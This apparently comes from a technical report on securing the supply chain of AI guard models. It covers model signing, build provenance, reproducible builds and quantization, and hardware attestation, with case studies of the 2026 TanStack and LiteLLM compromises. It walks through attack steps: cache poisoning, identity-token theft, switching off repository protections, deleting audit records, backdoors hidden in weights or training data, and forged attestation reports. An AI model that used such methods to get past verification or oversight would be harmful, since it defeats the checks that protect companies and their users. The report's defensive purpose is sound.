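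For automatic updates, the company can instead reject any version older than the one it already runs, using the signing time in the log or a version number signed by the publisher. This prevents a rollback, but an attacker who controls the download server can still withhold the next update without the company noticing. TUF addresses this by putting an expiry date on the signed description of the latest release. If no fresh description arrives in time, the company's software reports a problem.

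### Common failures and their remedies

Anyone with a Google account can use Sigstore to make a valid signature on any file, so a tool that accepts every valid signature gives almost no protection. Sigstore describes accepting any valid signature as a common mistake. One Sigstore library has the word "Unsafe" in the name of the option that skips the identity check, to warn programmers. To verify a keyless signature, the OMS tool requires both the account and the identity provider, because a less careful provider might confirm the same email address for somebody else.

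The company also has to learn the signer's correct identity from a reliable source. The Python Software Foundation publishes a table with the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed version of Python. Many projects could name the signer on their main page, but the LiteLLM attackers controlled the account of the project's chief executive and could have edited such a page. It is safer to record the signer when first adopting a validator, and to ask the supplier through another channel if the signer changes.

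Stored keys raise the same difficulty. NVIDIA's instructions for verifying its models tell users to download the public certificate from the online catalogue that also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace both the models and the certificate. Sigstore advises getting keys and certificates through a separate channel, because a compromised server could supply the attacker's own. A company that saved NVIDIA's certificate before the attack would notice the replacement.

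Someone who steals a stored signing key can sign for as long as recipients trust that key. With keyless signing, the thief needs access to the publisher's account, so Sigstore recommends a second login factor such as a hardware token. Recipients cannot tell whether the publisher uses one, because the login standard gives Sigstore no way to check. A second factor also does not help when malicious code gets into a pipeline that signs automatically. LiteLLM's own pipeline signed a malicious release this way on 21 October 2026, seven months after the March attack.

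Sigstore's *Security Model* explains that Fulcio avoids the need to revoke certificates by making them expire quickly, but the signatures made with them remain valid. If an attacker hijacks an account for an hour and signs a malicious guard model, that model will still pass verification after the owner recovers the account. The verifier can block it with a list of digests to reject. Sigstore suggests that a small organisation might manage with such a list and signatures from one fixed party.

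If a long-lived signing key is stolen, the publisher can revoke it and state when the theft happened, so that recipients keep accepting earlier signatures. This works only if an independent party recorded the signing times. Otherwise the thief can backdate a new signature, and the publisher has to re-sign all its old models with a new key.

The tool that verifies signatures can itself be faulty or tampered with. The OMS tool had a serious bug of this kind. Before version 1.0.1, its command-line program could detect an invalid signature and still report that verification had passed. It also returned the exit code for success, so an automated pipeline would have continued. This was an ordinary programming mistake, but it had the same effect that an attacker trying to disable verification would want.

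A company can test for such a bug by changing one byte in a copy of the model and checking whether the tool rejects it. That test won't expose a tool that an attacker has altered to accept one particular malicious model. The tool comes from PyPI, the registry that distributed the malicious LiteLLM and guardrails-ai packages, and its listing names eight dependencies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends installing it in a mode that checks the download against a known digest. If the company's source for that digest is wrong, a second verifying program, written by other people and running on another machine, would give some protection.

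### The cost of hashing large models

The recipient has to read every byte of the model to compute its digests. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Saving the model to disk took 34 seconds.

Standard hashing is slow because each step needs the result of the last one. Sentry runs on the graphics processor (GPU), which can do thousands of calculations at once. It cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them simultaneously, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single digest is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. In most tests, the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the ordinary processor (CPU). The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. Gains were much smaller with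 SHA-256, the function that OMS users are most likely to meet, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

Sentry also reads the weights after loading, where the GPU will use them, so it catches changes to the copy on disk that an earlier check would miss. The fastest version needed 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler one that first copied the weights into one place needed 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself. However, Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware, and Gan and Ghodsi assume that the verifying machine is secure. Its model digest covers the weights, so the altered settings file in the example would need a separate check.

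The ordinary method is probably fast enough for a guard model. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB. At the slowest rate implied by the GPT2-XL measurement, hashing it would take about 50 seconds, and a company could do that each time it starts the service. The OMS tool can also split large files into pieces and hash them in parallel. Hashing time is a stronger objection for the largest models. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a 131 GB Llama 3.1 package, which would take almost seven minutes to hash at the same rate. A company that starts new servers whenever demand rises would notice that delay.

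### Usability and adoption

Keyless signing, which replaces long-lived keys with short-lived credentials, was supposed to make signatures easier to use. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for remaining difficulties in about 3,900 GitHub discussions of Sigstore and four other such systems from November 2021 to November 2025. Problems were especially common in the command-line tools, in setting policies and in verifying signatures. The number of reported problems fell substantially for several projects but rose for one, OpenPubKey.

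These counts may be misleading, since projects with fewer users get fewer complaints and people who give up on verification may not report anything. Still, the location of the problems is worrying. Publishers have less work to do with keys, but recipients have to specify whom they trust, and a mistake there can make the signature worthless. In IBM's instructions, for example, the signer's email address is in lower case in the text but has capital letters in the command. A user who copies the lower-case version may get an error if the tool's comparison is case-sensitive, and may then be tempted to skip the identity check.

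NVIDIA has gone furthest among the large model hubs in signing models. Since March 2025, it has used OMS to sign all of its own models in the NGC Catalog, and it marks them with a "Signed" badge. The 131 GB Llama 3.1 package has this badge, although Meta developed the model. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original.

According to OpenSSF, Google's Kaggle has tried a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them with the usual tools. OpenSSF also lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but the details it gives describe an experiment. Automatic signing would remove most of the work for authors. It would not protect a model against tampering before the upload, and recipients would still have to verify the signature.

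On Hugging Face, publishers can place an OMS signature file next to a model, and users can check it with a separate tool. In April 2025, Red Hat listed integration with the hub as a future possibility. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured how many artifacts were signed, and how well, on Hugging Face, PyPI, Docker Hub and the Java registry Maven. The measurements predate OMS, and there appears to be no newer public count of signed models. The study also found that registries got more signatures when they made signing mandatory, and better ones when they provided dedicated tools. NVIDIA's policy for its own models works like a mandate, and Kaggle's prototype is a dedicated tool. A company that downloads a guard model from another publisher may well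 find no signature to verify. It can then record the digests of the version it has tested and reject any later download that differs, but it has no cryptographic evidence of who published the first copy.

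## Checking the source and the build

The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a valid signature from the real project. Besides checking who published a file, a customer can check its provenance, the signed record of how it was made. In two attacks in 2026, attackers got into the system that produces this record.

### What a provenance record contains

Suppose the rule library in the invoice example is an open-source package called payrules, and its developers build it on GitHub. The provenance for version 2.4.0 might contain the following entries.

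| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | payrules-2.4.0, with its SHA-256 digest |
| Source | Repository payrules-org/payrules, revision 7c1e… |
| Builder | A build machine hosted by GitHub |
| Workflow | release.yml, from the branch "main" |
| Parameters | Version number 2.4.0 |
| Inputs | Packages and tools that the build downloaded, with their digests |
| Times | Start and end of the build |

The subject ties the record to one exact file, so nobody can attach a good record to a different package. The list of inputs is less dependable, because SLSA's specification only requires builders to make a best effort to list every input.

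The build platform supplies the facts about the build, and the signature identifies a workflow instead of a person. On GitHub, a running job can request a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow. The job exchanges this token for a Sigstore certificate, much as a developer would after logging in with a Google account. Anyone who obtains the token while the job is running can therefore sign as that workflow.

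### What SLSA requires

SLSA's Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At Level 2, the build must run on a hosted platform, and customers must be able to authenticate the provenance. According to SLSA, this is enough to stop dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes an impostor package under a name that the customer's software will pick up. The attacker cannot get authentic provenance that names the genuine repository.

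Level 3 adds isolation. The platform must make it impossible for:

- one build to put false entries into a cache that another build uses
- a build to reach the platform's secrets, including the key that signs provenance
- one build to affect the environment of a later build

The platform must also generate or verify every field of the record in a part of the system that the build cannot alter. Customers at Level 3 rely on the platform, instead of relying on every developer who can influence the pipeline, as they do at Level 2. GitHub projects can currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but then they and their customers depend on whoever controls that workflow.

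The build levels do not cover how code gets into the repository. If a maintainer adds a backdoor to payrules, a Level 3 platform will still build it and produce an accurate record of the build. SLSA's Source Track, part of version 1.2, covers this earlier stage. It records which accounts made a change, whether the change met the project's review requirements, and whether branch protection (GitHub's rules against unapproved changes) was active at the time. The highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to each change, so an attacker who steals one maintainer's account still needs a second.

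### A customer's policy

Like a signature, provenance helps only if the customer's software checks it. For payrules, the invoice company could require that:

1. the signature is valid and the digest matches the downloaded file
2. the source is the official repository, identified by its permanent number as well as its name
3. the builder is one that the company has accepted as meeting Build Level 3
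4. the workflow is release.yml from the main branch, with no unexpected parameters
5. a source record shows that someone other than the author reviewed the revision

If an update fails any of these checks, the pipeline keeps the version it already has and alerts an employee.

Doing this for every dependency takes a lot of work. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, in which a trusted party checks several kinds of attestation and signs a single statement of the result. The company then has much less to check itself, but the party that issues the summaries becomes another supplier whose verdicts it has to trust.

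### TanStack: accurate records of a compromised build

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. These versions carried valid provenance. The attack was part of the same campaign as the malicious guardrails-ai release and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

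According to SLSA's analysis, the attackers combined three weaknesses. A TanStack workflow measured how proposed changes affected the size of the project's code. This workflow ran code from outsiders' proposals with the project's own privileges, so the attackers could run their code there without anyone accepting their proposal. Their code placed altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded those files. Code in them read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's conditions for publishing.

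The resulting records correctly named a GitHub-hosted builder, the TanStack/router repository and the release workflow on the main branch. The malicious code had run inside the same job that the platform recorded.

According to SLSA, the packages did not have valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, although several reports said they did. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the build platform did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. It lacked all three properties listed above: an earlier run poisoned the cache, the build could access the signing identity, and the attackers' code persisted between runs through the cache.

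Most of the checks in the payrules policy would have done little to stop the malicious packages. The digest, signature, repository and workflow were all correct. The packages would probably have passed the review check too, because the malicious code came from the cache and never entered the main source. Only the requirement for a Level 3 builder would have rejected them. That requirement would also have rejected TanStack's legitimate releases and every other package that relies on npm's built-in provenance, so a company that enforced it would lose many of its suppliers.

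SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack, which is convincing for the poisoned cache. But the platform would not have fixed the workflow that ran outsiders' code. SLSA places that flaw outside its scope, and attackers can also use it to steal publishing credentials. Isolating builds from each other also does not protect against the same malicious code in a package that the build downloads on purpose.

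A much simpler check, an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package, could have exposed the attack within minutes, by SLSA's estimate. Both runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests found a problem, but by then the packages had already been published with the stolen token. A failed run should not normally lead to a release, yet standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether the run succeeded. The alert would miss an attacker who took care not to break the tests, but it takes very little effort to add.

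### Trusted Publishing and the npm flaw

TanStack published through Trusted Publishing, a feature of npm and PyPI that replaces stored upload passwords. A project registers its repository and workflow with the registry. To publish, the workflow presents its identity token from GitHub, and the registry accepts the upload if the token matches the registration. This leaves no long-lived password to steal, which would have made the March attack on LiteLLM harder. The TanStack attackers instead stole the short-lived token during the run.

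The registry also has to identify the repository correctly. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes Bloom Security's finding that npm identified a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. If a project moves to a new address, somebody else may be able to register the old one, and a registry that compares only names cannot distinguish between the two owners.

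Bloom identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. An attacker would not have needed to steal any credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. Bloom also described blocking a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages, but that does not show that anyone had exploited the flaw. A company that writes its own provenance policy can make the same mistake as npm, so the payrules policy includes the repository's permanent number.

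### LiteLLM 1.107.0: malware from the project's own pipeline

LiteLLM's release process published malware on 21 October, even though the project had rebuilt that process after the March attack. It had adopted Trusted Publishing, moved releases into a separate repository and begun signing its container images.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the maintainers' root-cause report, traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. The staff soon noticed, overwrote the revision and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

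The key gave access to an internal installation of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The platform did this with a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted what the token could do. GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it doesn't ask for a second factor before sensitive changes. The attackers took the token on 10 October and used it to run workflows that sent them more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

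The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on 21 October the attackers tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. The release repository's strict rules about who could approve changes blocked the attempt. The attackers then used the owner's token to switch those rules off.

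A release still needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts it, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could release a version. The attackers started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
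| 10:08 to 11:08 | Attackers override the protections and change the source |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The container images appear |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | Attackers delete the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
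| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed or replaced the images |

The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 package was on PyPI for about 1 hour 45 minutes. Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they could use. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine.

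#### Why the March hardening did not stop it

LiteLLM designed its new process mainly to prevent another direct upload to PyPI with stolen credentials. The October attackers did not need a PyPI password, because they had taken over accounts that could control what the real pipeline published.

| Measure after March | What it protects against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and tests run in isolated environments | A malicious scanner reaching the release credentials | The attackers did not come through a scanner |
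| Separate repository for releases | An intruder in the main repository reaching the release process | The owner's token covered both repositories |
| Trusted Publishing | Theft of a long-lived PyPI password | The attackers ran the real release process |
| Image tags that nobody can change | Alteration of a published version | The attackers published a new version |
| Signed images | Images from an impostor | The real pipeline did the signing |

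After March, one of LiteLLM's goals was to reduce the number of secrets in its pipeline, but its workflows still had access to two engineers' tokens in October.

LiteLLM first wrote that the attackers had overcome "multiple independent security controls", but the root-cause report suggests the controls were less independent than that. The organisation's owner could switch most of them off, and one stolen token gave the attackers the owner's powers. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attackers could have removed the release approval rule even if LiteLLM had not relaxed it. They believe the attackers used two engineers' tokens because this left fewer suspicious entries in the audit logs. Keeping the original rule would at least have forced the attackers to make another conspicuous change.

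#### What LiteLLM changed

Jensen and Wang report that during the investigation, LiteLLM removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was sure was safe. It then began revoking every token for every internal system, including systems it had no reason to think the attackers had reached. The revocation addresses the original mistake most directly. LiteLLM also replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing in November. On 2 November it announced changes to its release schedule, which are relevant because the push for frequent releases had weakened approval.

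Customers who verify an image now have to specify the release workflow that signed it, according to the instructions in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026). This protects them against a thief who has copied an old key. It would probably not have exposed the October release, since the attackers changed the release repository and then ran its usual workflow, so the certificate would have named the workflow customers are told to expect.

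Provenance, which LiteLLM was planning to add in March, would have helped only if it recorded the repository the code came from. GitHub's standard provenance describes the repository whose workflow ran, which here was LiteLLM's release repository. If that workflow downloads the code from somewhere else, the record may omit that address. LiteLLM would have to record it explicitly, and customers would have to compare it with the correct address character by character, since few people would notice an extra hyphen. A source record for the release repository could also have shown that someone had switched off its protections, unless the attackers could use the owner's token to falsify that record.

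### Rebuilding from source

A customer can avoid relying on the original pipeline if a third party, which SLSA calls a rebuilder, builds the same source on separate machines. Rebuilders can publish their own packages for customers to install, or compare their result with the official package and report any difference.

The comparison works best if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same file, down to the last bit. Many builds are not. A compiler may write the current time or the name of a folder into the program, or a packaging tool may store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers can remove such differences by fixing the date, sorting the files and specifying the exact version of every tool. Anyone can then check a release with a single comparison of digests:

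H(rebuilt file) = H(published file)

If the digests differ, someone has to find out why. If they match, either both builds were faithful to the source or the same problem affected both.

A rebuild of the TanStack packages would have differed from the official ones, because the rebuilder would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache. A rebuild of LiteLLM 1.107.0 from LiteLLM's official source would also have differed, because SafeDep found that the malicious code was not in that source, according to the news digest Glonce (2026). But a rebuilder that automatically followed LiteLLM's release instructions on 21 October would have fetched the code from the lookalike repository and reproduced the malware. Rebuilders therefore need their own record of where the source is.

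In the xz-utils backdoor of 2024, the published source archive contained a build script that was missing from the public repository. The script activated malicious code hidden among the test files. Rebuilding from the archive would therefore have reproduced the backdoor, but building from the repository would not have. If an attacker puts the entire backdoor into the official source, every rebuild will contain it.

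A simpler version of this check works for Python packages, because they often contain the source files. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the matching revisions in its repository and published the digests of 20 versions it had found to be clean. A customer could make the same comparison for each new version of the rule library before installing it. Compiled parts still need a proper rebuild, so the customer has to hold back the update until the rebuild has been checked.

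### Compilers and the "trusting trust" problem

Independent rebuilders may all use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable file. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* by describing a compiler with two hidden functions. The first adds a backdoor to the program that checks passwords whenever the compiler builds it. The second adds both hidden functions to any new version of the compiler that it builds.

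The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the compiler's source. Someone who reads the source of the compiler and the password program will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler does not help, because only the existing compiler can do it, and that compiler adds the hidden functions to the new one. If every rebuilder uses this compiler, their files will match and all contain the backdoor.

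David A. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It requires a second compiler from an unrelated source. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T the second compiler. X(s) stands for the file that a compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source, so A(s) = A. The tester then does the following:

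1. Compile the source with the second compiler: B = T(s)
2. Compile the source again with the result: C = B(s)
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit

B and an uncompromised A will contain different bytes, because T translates code in its own way. However, they come from the same source, so they should do the same thing when they run. Both should therefore translate s into the same file, making C identical to A. If A contains hidden functions that are not in s, C will lack them and the comparison will fail.

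The method depends on T not containing a matching backdoor. T may have other faults, even other backdoors, as long as they do not affect this test, so it does not have to be completely trustworthy. The compilation also has to be reproducible, or C and A may differ for harmless reasons. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under its stated assumptions and demonstrated it on several compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

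For the invoice company, an attack through the compiler is much less likely than one through an unrevoked key. None of the validator compromises of 2026 is known to have involved a compiler attack. In 2015, though, attackers used altered copies of Apple's Xcode to add malware to many iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. The poisoned TanStack cache was similar to Thompson's attack but simpler. In both, the published source was clean and the malicious code was in something that the build used.

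### How far this extends to trained weights

A provenance record for a guard model can list the digests of the training data, the training program and its settings, and the base model the publisher usually starts from. Repeating the training to check the result is much harder.

One obstacle to repeating the training is the amount of computation it takes. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose the guard model has 8 billion parameters, and its publisher adapted it from a base model with 100 million tokens of labelled examples. Repeating the adaptation would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over three hours on a GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, repeating that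 stage would take the same GPU about 57 years.

An outside party could afford to repeat the final training run from the same base model, which could reveal whether someone tampered with the original run. A backdoor already in the base model might survive both runs.

The other obstacle is that repeating a training run often produces different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can matter. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run or between types of GPU. The differences start tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so they can grow. The digests of the two models will then differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

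Publishers can make their software use a fixed order, which usually slows it down, but they generally still need the same hardware and software versions to reproduce the weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) describe a way to repeat training exactly on different GPUs. The trainer computes with extra precision, rounds the intermediate results and records the rounding decisions that might otherwise differ between GPUs. They got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, far fewer than the guard model in the example.

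If the weights do not match exactly, the tester can compare how the two models behave. Matching behavior is weak evidence against a backdoor, because the tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Diverse double-compiling has no close equivalent for model training. It relies on correct compilers producing programs that do the same thing, but two different training programs can produce models that disagree about some invoices even if neither program has been compromised.

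Even an exact match would not reveal poisoned training data, since a second run on the same mislabelled examples would produce the same backdoor. Provenance is still useful if someone discovers the poisoning later, because the publisher can look up which models used that dataset and warn the companies that run them.

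## Whether the running validator is the one that was signed

Signatures and provenance cover the files that the invoice company downloads. Someone usually converts the guard model to a smaller format before deployment, and other software adds instructions to each input and applies a threshold to the output. Each of these steps can change a verdict while the signature on the original weights stays valid.

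### What can change after the signature check

| Part | What it does | A change that would let bad invoices through |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights | Store the model with fewer bits per weight | The converter alters some weights along the way |
| Prompt template | Surrounds each invoice with instructions for the model | The instructions no longer mention changed bank details |
| Threshold | Sets the score at which an invoice counts as suspicious | 0.5 becomes 0.9 |
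| Adapter | Modifies the model's behaviour | The program loads a more lenient adapter |
| Wrapper code | Sends the invoice to the model and turns the answer into a verdict | A timeout counts as approval |
| Inference engine | Runs the model | It cuts off long invoices before the bank details |

A signature on the weights alone does not cover the validator's templates, thresholds, adapters, wrapper code or inference engine. An OMS signature on the whole folder also covers any template, threshold or adapter stored there, but the gateway's own configuration may override them. The wrapper code and the inference engine are separate packages with their own suppliers.

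Such changes have affected large services, though the known cases did not involve validators. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the standing instructions of X's chatbot Grok. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

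### How rounding breaks the link to the signed weights

Quantization saves memory by rounding. The file format GGUF, which many people use to run models on their own computers, divides the weights into blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight in it has a small whole-number code. The inference engine then calculates

weight ≈ scale × code

Suppose two guard models, A and B, have different weights, and the converter uses a scale of 0.1 for both.

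| Weight in A | Weight in B | Code for both | Value after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.31 | −0.27 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 |

The original files have different digests, but the converted blocks are identical, so someone who has only the converted block cannot tell whether it came from A or B. Two honest conversions of the same signed model can also have different digests. For example, if another converter chose a scale of 0.11 for model A, the third code would be 4 instead of 5.

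### Repeating the conversion

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked how often an outsider could repeat a published conversion and get exactly the same file. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file. For each, they looked for four things:

- the original weights
- the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on a sample of text
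- the version of the conversion program
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings

No repository provided all four. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so Liu and Tsai also searched the publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen gave the program version, but none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting. The original weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the 198 models, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision weights.

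They then tried to reproduce ten files from five repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the published description and files, they succeeded with two. After they supplied two missing details, they could reproduce nine on an x86 processor, the usual type in servers. One detail was the precision of each part of the models, because the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision than the file names suggested. The other was whether the program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The tenth file came from an older version of the conversion program, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

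The rounding setting matters because the converter searches for the best scale in each block, and a tiny difference can change which one it picks. With default settings, an ARM machine and an x86 machine produced different files in three of the four formats tested, but all four matched once the combined rounding was switched off. Switching it off had no measurable effect on model quality, but in September 2026 this was still not the default in llama.cpp, the main conversion program.

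The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and program version, and none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. Using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors, the tables of numbers that hold the weights. An outsider therefore needs the publisher's calibration file to reproduce the model exactly.

If a checker instead accepts small differences and looks only for suspicious ones, it can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small random changes could pass as ordinary variation if the checker did not know the build environment. A small targeted change passed all their statistical measures. Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't work well either. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million large blocks, and by their formula a checker would have to recompute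 about 810,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding 100 altered ones.

The study therefore recommends exact reproduction. Whoever converts the model would sign a manifest containing the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and the tokenizer and template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log. Exact reproduction would not expose a signed original designed to misbehave only after quantization. The study covers only conversion with llama.cpp on CPUs, and methods that use GPUs may be harder to reproduce.

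If the invoice company can get the signed original, a simpler option is to verify the signature, convert the model itself and record the digest of the result. It then has to trust its conversion program, but it no longer has to reproduce someone else's build environment.

### A proposed chain of signed records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for linking these stages. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft defines signed records for the training data, the weights, the quantization, the deployment and each answer, and every record contains a digest of the one before it.

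The quantization record holds the digests of the original and converted weights, a digest of the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. The deployment record links the weights to a key used to sign the model's answers. Each signature covers the answer, the time, the digest of the weights and, optionally, the request. The invoice company could later use these signatures to show which model the service claimed had approved a payment.

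Liu and Tsai object that the draft does not require the calibration file, and that a digest of the conversion tool is not enough to build an equivalent one. Limits on rounding errors could also miss a small targeted change. In the March 2026 version, the deployment record has no field for the prompt template or the threshold.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying the output of commercial models, points out a more basic difficulty with signed answers. The receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. An attacker who controls the serving software could use the software's key to sign false statements about which model is running. The March version of Sharif's proposal expired on 2 October 2026. Sharif published a second version in August, but the proposal is not an IETF standard.

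### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is an attempt to get evidence from the hardware instead of from the software it runs. It requires a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter through ordinary software. Suppose the invoice company runs its guard model on such a machine at a cloud provider:

1. The processor loads the guard model's server program into the protected area and computes a digest of it, called the measurement.
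2. The company's gateway sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key tied to the hardware.
4. The gateway checks the signature and uses the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine processor and is still valid.
5. The gateway compares the measurement with the value it expects, called the reference value.
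6. If everything matches, the gateway starts sending invoices.

The initial measurement may not include the weights, which the server often loads later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a server program that computes a digest of the weights and adds it to the signed report. The company can rely on that digest because it has already checked the program that computes it. The server could report its template and threshold in the same way. A Microsoft Azure service publishes which versions of the model, the inference software and the standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

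If the guard model runs on a GPU, the gateway needs a second report for that chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass.

#### Where the expected value comes from

The company can calculate the reference value itself if the server program is open source and its build is reproducible. For a proprietary program, it usually has to accept the value the developer supplies. In that case, as Imamura points out, attestation shows only that a program with that digest is running. An attacker who controls the release pipeline, as LiteLLM's attackers did in October, could publish malware together with a matching reference value.

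Imamura proposes running security audits of proprietary code inside a TEE. The TEE would sign the audit's results together with a digest of the code, so customers could check them without seeing the code. The same method could certify a guard model's score on a benchmark. Developers could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so customers should specify which audits they require. Imamura's prototype covers only the first step, scanning a Python program.

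#### An experiment with a guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested attestation on an AI agent whose developer might skip the promised safety check. They ran the agent and the checking code in a protected environment on Amazon Web Services. In simulated attacks, they changed a line of the checking code, a byte of the signed report or the agent's response, and verification correctly failed every time.

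Protection made the checks and responses 25% to 38% slower, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent. A tenth of a second hardly matters when processing an invoice, and the extra cost is small compared with the cost of a fraudulent payment.

However, the checking code called the guard model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service. The measurement covered only the code that sent the request, so somebody could have replaced the model without changing the measurement. Llama Guard 3 also caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in Jin and colleagues' test, and they rightly warn against advertising proof that a check ran as proof of safety.

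#### What the 2025 hardware attacks imply

In 2025, researchers showed that an attack they called TEE.fail could extract the keys used to sign attestation reports. It requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for software that is not running in protected hardware, and the gateway will accept the report until the manufacturer revokes the key.

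Intel (2025) says its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. How far a report can be trusted therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. Imamura recommends a neutral host with tightly controlled data centres, such as a large cloud provider. The invoice company should put less trust in a report from a server in its validator supplier's own office. The 2026 attackers worked remotely, so attestation could still have hindered someone like them who tried to swap a validator on a running server.

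### Testing a model through its API

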